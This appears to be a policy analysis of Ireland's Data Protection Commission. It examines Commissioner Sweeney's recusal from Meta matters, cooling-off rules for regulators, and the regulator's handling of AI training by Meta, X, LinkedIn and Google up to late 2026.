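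The ICCL cannot force the European Commission to act. Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, explained this in a 2022 letter about an earlier ICCL complaint concerning Ireland, published as *How the European Commission responded to concerns that it collects insufficient information*. The Commission has "wide discretion" over whether and when to start a procedure, and the Ombudsman can ask it to look at a complaint again only if it was manifestly wrong about the facts or the law. It would be difficult to challenge a refusal based on the weakness of the case, but easier to challenge one based on a lack of power to act, given what happened in Hungary and Belgium.

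### The recusal

In spring 2026 Sweeney explained her own safeguards at a Washington summit held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The day before, Max Schrems had told the summit that it was "mind-blowing" for a former Meta lobbyist to have joined the DPC. According to Bracy, Sweeney replied that some scrutiny was appropriate and that she already had duties under Ireland's laws on ethics in public office, lobbying and official secrets, and under the Data Protection Act. Broadly, the ethics laws require officials to disclose interests, the lobbying laws put lobbying on a public register, and the official secrets laws penalise leaks of official information.

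The three Commissioners agreed to Sweeney's recusal on her first day because of how her position might look. She did not attribute it to any of these laws. She said that she would take no part in "any decisions that related to either Meta or Stripe" or in "related matters that occurred or arose" while she worked at those companies. According to Bracy, she worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021 and at Stripe from 2021 to 2022.

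Her words can be read broadly, to mean that she takes no part in any decision about either company and that the dates limit only the "related matters". They can also be read narrowly, to mean that the dates limit everything, so she can decide a case about Meta if it arose after she left the company.

| Matter before the DPC | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The Meta advertising cases, which began in 2018 | Stands aside | Stands aside |
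| A practice that Meta began in 2020 and still continues | Stands aside | Unclear |
| A new inquiry into something Meta did in 2026 | Stands aside | May take part |
| A case about a client of Milltown Partners | May take part | May take part |

The phrase "any decisions" supports the broad reading. So does the aim of avoiding a bad impression, because the public is unlikely to distinguish between old and new Meta cases. But the dates support the narrow reading, since there would be little reason to include them if she stood aside from everything to do with Meta. The punctuation is not decisive, because a journalist wrote down the remarks from speech.

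On either reading, the reported terms do not cover Sweeney's most recent job, at Milltown Partners. If her clients there included a company that the DPC supervises, that tie would be about four years more recent than her tie to Meta. Her clients are not publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether there is a conflict.

The word "decisions" is also vague. Sweeney did not say whether she stays out of discussions about Meta, the choice of cases to investigate, or the conduct of litigation. General guidance to the industry might not count as a decision about Meta, though it can matter to the company as much as a ruling against it.

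A written policy could answer these questions, but the DPC does not appear to have published one. The DPC would not need the government's permission to adopt one, because it has "complete independence" in choosing how to govern itself, according to its review of governance models (Data Protection Commission, 2023). An agreement among three colleagues may work well, but they can change it without anyone outside noticing. Mason Hayes & Curran has published clearer terms for Dixon's consultancy than the DPC has for Sweeney's recusal.

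When Sweeney withdraws from a case, Hogan and Sunderland can decide it together, or the DPC can authorise one of them to decide it alone. If they disagree on a matter reserved to the whole Commission, Hogan has the casting vote.

Under the broad reading, the DPC has the same two-person leadership for Meta cases that it had before October 2025. That is better for public confidence, but it gives the DPC less help where its legal workload is heaviest, because Meta companies bring most of the court challenges. This drawback of choosing someone from Meta was foreseeable.

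### Industry experience and cooling-off periods

Sweeney gave Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, as an example of successful hiring from industry. In November 2026, the regulator gained another prominent recruit from industry when Peter Burke, the Minister for Culture, Communications and Sport, appointed former Twitter executive Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner. As with Sweeney, publicjobs had run an open competition, according to Irish Legal News' *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland’s Online Safety Commissioner*.

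The regulator presented McSweeney's time in industry as an advantage. Heslin (2026) wrote in *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* that a decade at Twitter had given her "a deep understanding of how online platforms work". McSweeney had also spent eight years in senior posts with the police in Ireland and Northern Ireland, and advised the Attorney General's office and the Department of Justice. She will oversee the regulator's policy and research division and work on the online safety rules with John Evans, the Digital Services Commissioner.

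She settled a High Court action against Twitter (now X) in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). X could therefore also argue that a former opponent in court should not regulate it. It is too early to say whether her appointment supports Sweeney's argument about industry experience, but it suggests that the protests of 2025 have not made the Irish state wary of candidates from the large platforms.

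The main alternative is a cooling-off period of some years between working for a regulated company and joining its regulator. The EDRi letter asked for "revolving-door restrictions" at EU level but did not propose a length. McGarr pointed out that all of Ireland's earlier Commissioners had come from the public sector, and said it was controversial to take the first private-sector one "directly" from such a contested company. However, Sweeney had held two other jobs in the four years since she left Meta.

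A two- or three-year ban on former Meta staff would therefore not have stopped her appointment unless it also covered consultancies that work for regulated companies. Banning everyone who had worked for those companies or their advisers would exclude many of the people with the data protection skills that Article 53 requires. A ban limited to lobbyists would exclude fewer of them, because privacy lawyers and engineers could still apply.

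A waiting period before joining a regulator also doesn't address how members might be influenced by the jobs they may want next. Peers (2014), commenting on the Hungarian ruling, wrote that a supervisor might worry about finding work after leaving office, and that private employers might avoid someone out of favour with the government. A Commissioner who hopes to return to the technology industry could have a similar reason not to offend its largest employers. Restrictions on the jobs members take after leaving would address that risk more directly, and Article 54 already requires each state to legislate on incompatible occupations after a member's term.

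## What the DPC has done on AI before and after the appointment

The DPC's power over AI comes mainly from the GDPR. Training a model on people's posts uses personal data, so a company must have a legal basis for it, tell people about it and respect their right to object. As lead authority for Meta, Google, LinkedIn, X and others, the DPC has a say in what data some of the most widely used AI models are trained on.

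### Duties under the AI Act

Before Sweeney arrived, the DPC also gained a role under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Ireland spread enforcement across its existing regulators. The government designated them by statutory instrument on 29 July 2025, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament. *Ireland's new Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (ICS, 2026) lists the DPC among 13 "market surveillance authorities", each of which oversees AI in its own field.

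The Oireachtas later created the Irish powers to go with it in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), enacted on 21 July 2026. The Act allows an authority's officers to issue contravention and prohibition notices and to refer suspected breaches for a fine, but each provision takes effect only when the Minister for Enterprise makes an order. In early August the government appointed the board of a new AI Office to coordinate the regulators, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

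New parts of the EU's AI Act took effect that same week, but others have been delayed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and in June 2026 Lynch and Davis still described amendments to the AI Act as forthcoming.

Under the Irish Act, an adjudicator appointed by the minister decides whether a company has broken the rules and what it should pay, whereas the DPC decides both under the GDPR. The new procedure appears to cover the DPC, because the Act amends the legislation of three other regulators but not the Data Protection Act. A Commissioner's past employment should therefore matter less for fines under the AI Act, although the DPC would still choose which cases to investigate and refer. All the cases below were brought under data protection law, which gives the Commissioners more control.

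### The cases under Hogan and Sunderland

Hogan and Sunderland had been in office for a few weeks when Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model, the technology behind its chatbot, on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns. On 6 June noyb complained to regulators in Ireland, Austria, France, Italy and several other countries, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash*. Eight days later Meta paused the plan. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC attributed the pause to "intensive engagement".

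noyb's complaints may have helped, but Meta's response suggests that the DPC had pressed it. The company said it was "disappointed by the request", since it had taken regulators' feedback into account and they had known of the plan since March. It called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*.

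X began training its Grok models on EU users' public posts on 7 May 2024 but did not start offering an opt-out until 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*. After talks with X, the DPC asked the High Court to intervene under section 134 of the 2018 Act, which covers urgent requests to suspend data processing. It was the first lead supervisory authority to take such a step, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

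The judge agreed that the matter was urgent, because X had introduced its safeguards months late and not for all users at once. X argued that it had informed users and given them a simple control, but on 8 August it agreed to suspend its use of the data. It made that undertaking permanent on 4 September, which ended the case (Data Protection Commission (2024)).

The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X promised nothing about later posts, although Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan* described the undertaking as a permanent halt to training on EU users' public posts without consent. noyb, which had complained to nine authorities, objected that the DPC had not pursued the core violations. This criticism was fair because the settlement, though it protected users quickly, left open whether the training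 had been lawful.

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on how far companies process personal data at each stage of training and running an AI model, and how regulators should assess the legal basis for that processing. The DPC sought its peers' views before drafting a decision this time, after the EDPB had overruled its draft decisions in the behavioural advertising cases. Also in September 2024, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks to individuals before using their data to develop its PaLM 2 model.

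The EDPB's opinion, issued in December 2024, gave regulators general criteria and did not rule on any company. It left companies free to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. To use this basis, a company must show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest.

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and set 27 May 2025 as its new start date. The DPC consulted the other European regulators and made recommendations. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the resulting changes, including a simpler objection form, longer notice, measures to filter and de-identify the data, and updated risk assessments. Meta also had to produce a report, expected in October 2025, on how well its safeguards were working.

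The DPC did not declare Meta's AI training lawful. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, questioned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* whether Meta could reuse posts people had shared for social reasons, and whether it needed all of them. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne for an injunction, arguing that Meta should obtain users' consent rather than just let them opt out, but the court refused on 23 May.

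In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz answers that developers cannot get consent from everyone whose data they use because so much of it comes from public websites. This is convincing for text taken from the open web but less so for Meta's own platforms. Meta notified all its users about the training, so it could have asked for their permission at the same time, though it would still have lacked consent from other people mentioned in their posts.

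In April 2025 the DPC returned to the question the X settlement had left open, and began an inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully and transparently to train Grok (Data Protection Commission (2025)). Commissioners Hogan and Sunderland made the decision, according to the announcement. Twenty months later, the DPC does not appear to have announced a result.

When critics of Sweeney's appointment accused the DPC in October 2025 of failing to act, they made an exception for these "recent AI scraping cases". Sweeney had only just arrived, so the concession was about the DPC under Hogan and Sunderland.

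### The record since October 2025

The DPC's first major AI announcement after Sweeney took office concerned LinkedIn. The company had told the DPC in March 2025 that it would start training its own models on European members' data in early November. On 7 November, the DPC said in its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) that LinkedIn had agreed to use less data from a shorter period, strengthen measures to exclude under-18s, and filter out potentially sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC also required a report within five months of the start of training.

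The DPC said it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, but it saw no need for further intervention "at present". The regulator has therefore examined the plan and let it proceed without telling users whether it is legal. The DPC had handled Meta in much the same way in May, and about seven of the eight months it spent on LinkedIn came before Sweeney's term, so the approach cannot be attributed to her.

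The DPC took tougher action in February 2026, after media reports that people were using Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. It contacted X and within weeks opened what Graham Doyle, a Deputy Commissioner, called "a large-scale inquiry" (Data Protection Commission (2026)). The inquiry is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing the personal data involved, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. Unlike the announcement of the 2025 inquiry, the 2026 announcement did not identify the Commissioners who decided to open the inquiry.

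In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the agent's users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cited Politico. An agent with access to a user's messages can also read what other people wrote to that user, and those people may not know that the user has an agent.

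The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, addressed this problem more broadly. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The DPC said that such training did not comply with the GDPR and that it had secured "clear commitments" from the companies not to do it. This is a much firmer legal position than any it has taken on public posts. On especially sensitive data, such as health information, it had commitments from only some of the companies and was still in talks.

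Neither the DPC nor Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* named the companies, which makes the commitments harder to check. If a company breaks its promise, users will not know it made one unless the DPC tells them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Meta, which runs WhatsApp and Messenger, was among the companies, or whether Sweeney should have stood aside.

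### The DPC's own account of its AI supervision

Most of the DPC's work on AI never becomes a formal case. Its staff review companies' plans before launch and suggest changes. The DPC described this work in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report it published in September 2026. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X over about 180 AI products and services. The DPC called the growth in this work "significant" and attributed it partly to generative AI.

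Two issues stood out: the use of legitimate interests as a basis for training and the need to tell people clearly what is happening to their data. Transparency featured in 72% of the supervision decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies thought they had good reasons to disclose little. For example, criminals who knew how an AI system detects fraud might learn to evade it. The DPC replied that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that later disclosure cannot make up for failing to do so. The DPC also reported improvements in data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) and in the protection of children.

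The DPC calls its supervision "voluntary" and "engagement-driven". It aims to get companies to build data protection into a product early and identify serious risks before they launch it in Europe. By this standard, supervision succeeds when a company changes a product before launch, even if the DPC never finds a breach or imposes a fine.

There is a good argument for working this way, because an inquiry that begins after launch may take years and removing someone's data from a trained model is difficult. But the parliamentary Justice Committee urged the DPC in 2021 to put enforcement ahead of guidance, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission (2026)). The DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently where companies do not deal with the risks, and its 2024 court action against X supports this.

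The DPC was also assessing its own work. Sunderland had held a leading role in supervising internet companies since 2022, so the report partly covers work he directed. Its count of products shows how busy DPC staff were, but not how many recommendations companies rejected or whether the changes worked after launch. An outside review of a sample of the 180 cases would be better evidence.

The report provides almost no evidence of Sweeney's influence because she was in office for only the last 80 days of the five years it covers, or about 4%. The number of engagements was growing, so the share that took place under her may have been somewhat larger, but nearly all the data come from before she took office.

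### Applying the recusal to AI cases

Sweeney's recusal may cover every decision about Meta (the broad reading) or only matters from her time there (the narrow one). The difference matters for Meta's AI training, because the company presented its plan to the DPC three years after she left. She must stay out of that matter under the broad reading, but under the narrow one she could take part and might have done so almost at once, because Meta's report on its safeguards was due in the month she took office.

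Even the narrow reading is difficult to apply. The training material is public posts, many of which people wrote while Sweeney worked for Meta. The Maltese regulator objected that training might be incompatible with the purpose for which Meta first collected the data. To decide that point, the DPC would have to consider what Meta told its users when they wrote those posts. A case that arose in 2024 could therefore depend on Meta's conduct while she was there, a problem the broad reading avoids.

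Under either reading, Sweeney can take part in cases about X or Google, including both Grok inquiries and any new High Court application against X, which by law only the Commission as a whole can make.

But a decision in one company's AI case can affect cases about other companies. X, Meta and LinkedIn have all trained models on users' posts, and the DPC says it tries to treat all companies that develop AI models "in the same manner". If the Commissioners decide in the Grok inquiry that X could rely on legitimate interests, Meta would cite that decision in its own defence, and the DPC would find it hard to reach a different result unless the facts differed in a relevant way. Sweeney could therefore affect Meta's position without taking part in a Meta case.

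It would be more proportionate for Sweeney to withdraw when the DPC settles a legal question on which a pending Meta case depends than to withdraw from every AI case. The terms she described in public do not include a rule for withdrawing over such questions. If she withdrew from every AI case, the DPC would have gained little from a third Commissioner in one of its busiest fields.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

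| | February 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Hogan and Sunderland | Hogan, Sunderland and Sweeney |
| Length | Nearly 20 months | Nearly 14 months |
| Urgent court action over AI | X | None announced |
| Inquiries opened into generative AI | Google, X | X |
| Companies that paused or dropped a use of data | Meta (for almost a year), X | X, several unnamed companies |
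| Training that went ahead after changes | Meta | LinkedIn |

Both before and after Sweeney's appointment, the DPC negotiated changes with most companies and used its formal powers mainly against X. This is some evidence against the fear that the appointment would halt AI enforcement. It is weak evidence about Sweeney herself, because Hogan and Sunderland are still a majority and could have continued their policy whatever she thought.

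The cases also changed for reasons unrelated to the leadership. The DPC has had the EDPB's criteria since December 2024, and by late 2026 it was dealing with agents that could read private messages, a more intrusive product than a chatbot trained on public posts. A firmer line on agents may reflect the greater risk rather than a tougher Commission. Each period has only a handful of public cases, too few to separate these influences.

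Inquiries also take too long to allow a comparison of results before and after the appointment. In July 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a data breach at Maynooth University, and it announced its decision in December 2024 (Data Protection Commission). If the Grok training inquiry took as long, the decision would come in September 2030, a month before Sweeney's term ends and more than a year after the current terms of Hogan and Sunderland end. Many inquiries are quicker, but a decision published in 2027 could still rest largely on work done before Sweeney arrived.

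If Sweeney favours her former employer, the effect should be clearest in cases about Meta. But she has withdrawn from those cases, so under the broad reading they provide no evidence about her. She may vote in cases about other companies, but there is less reason to suspect her of bias in them, and the DPC does not appear to publish individual votes. Outsiders also cannot assume that she took part in every decision open to her, because the DPC can authorise one Commissioner to decide a case alone.

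A sudden change in the DPC's conduct would still call for scrutiny, even though it would not prove who was responsible. Examples would be dropping the Grok inquiries without explanation, or starting to oppose its European peers on AI training after working closely with them. The DPC could make such scrutiny easier by naming the Commissioners behind each decision, as it did when it opened the Grok inquiry in April 2025. Outsiders could then at least check whether Sweeney had stayed out of the Meta cases.
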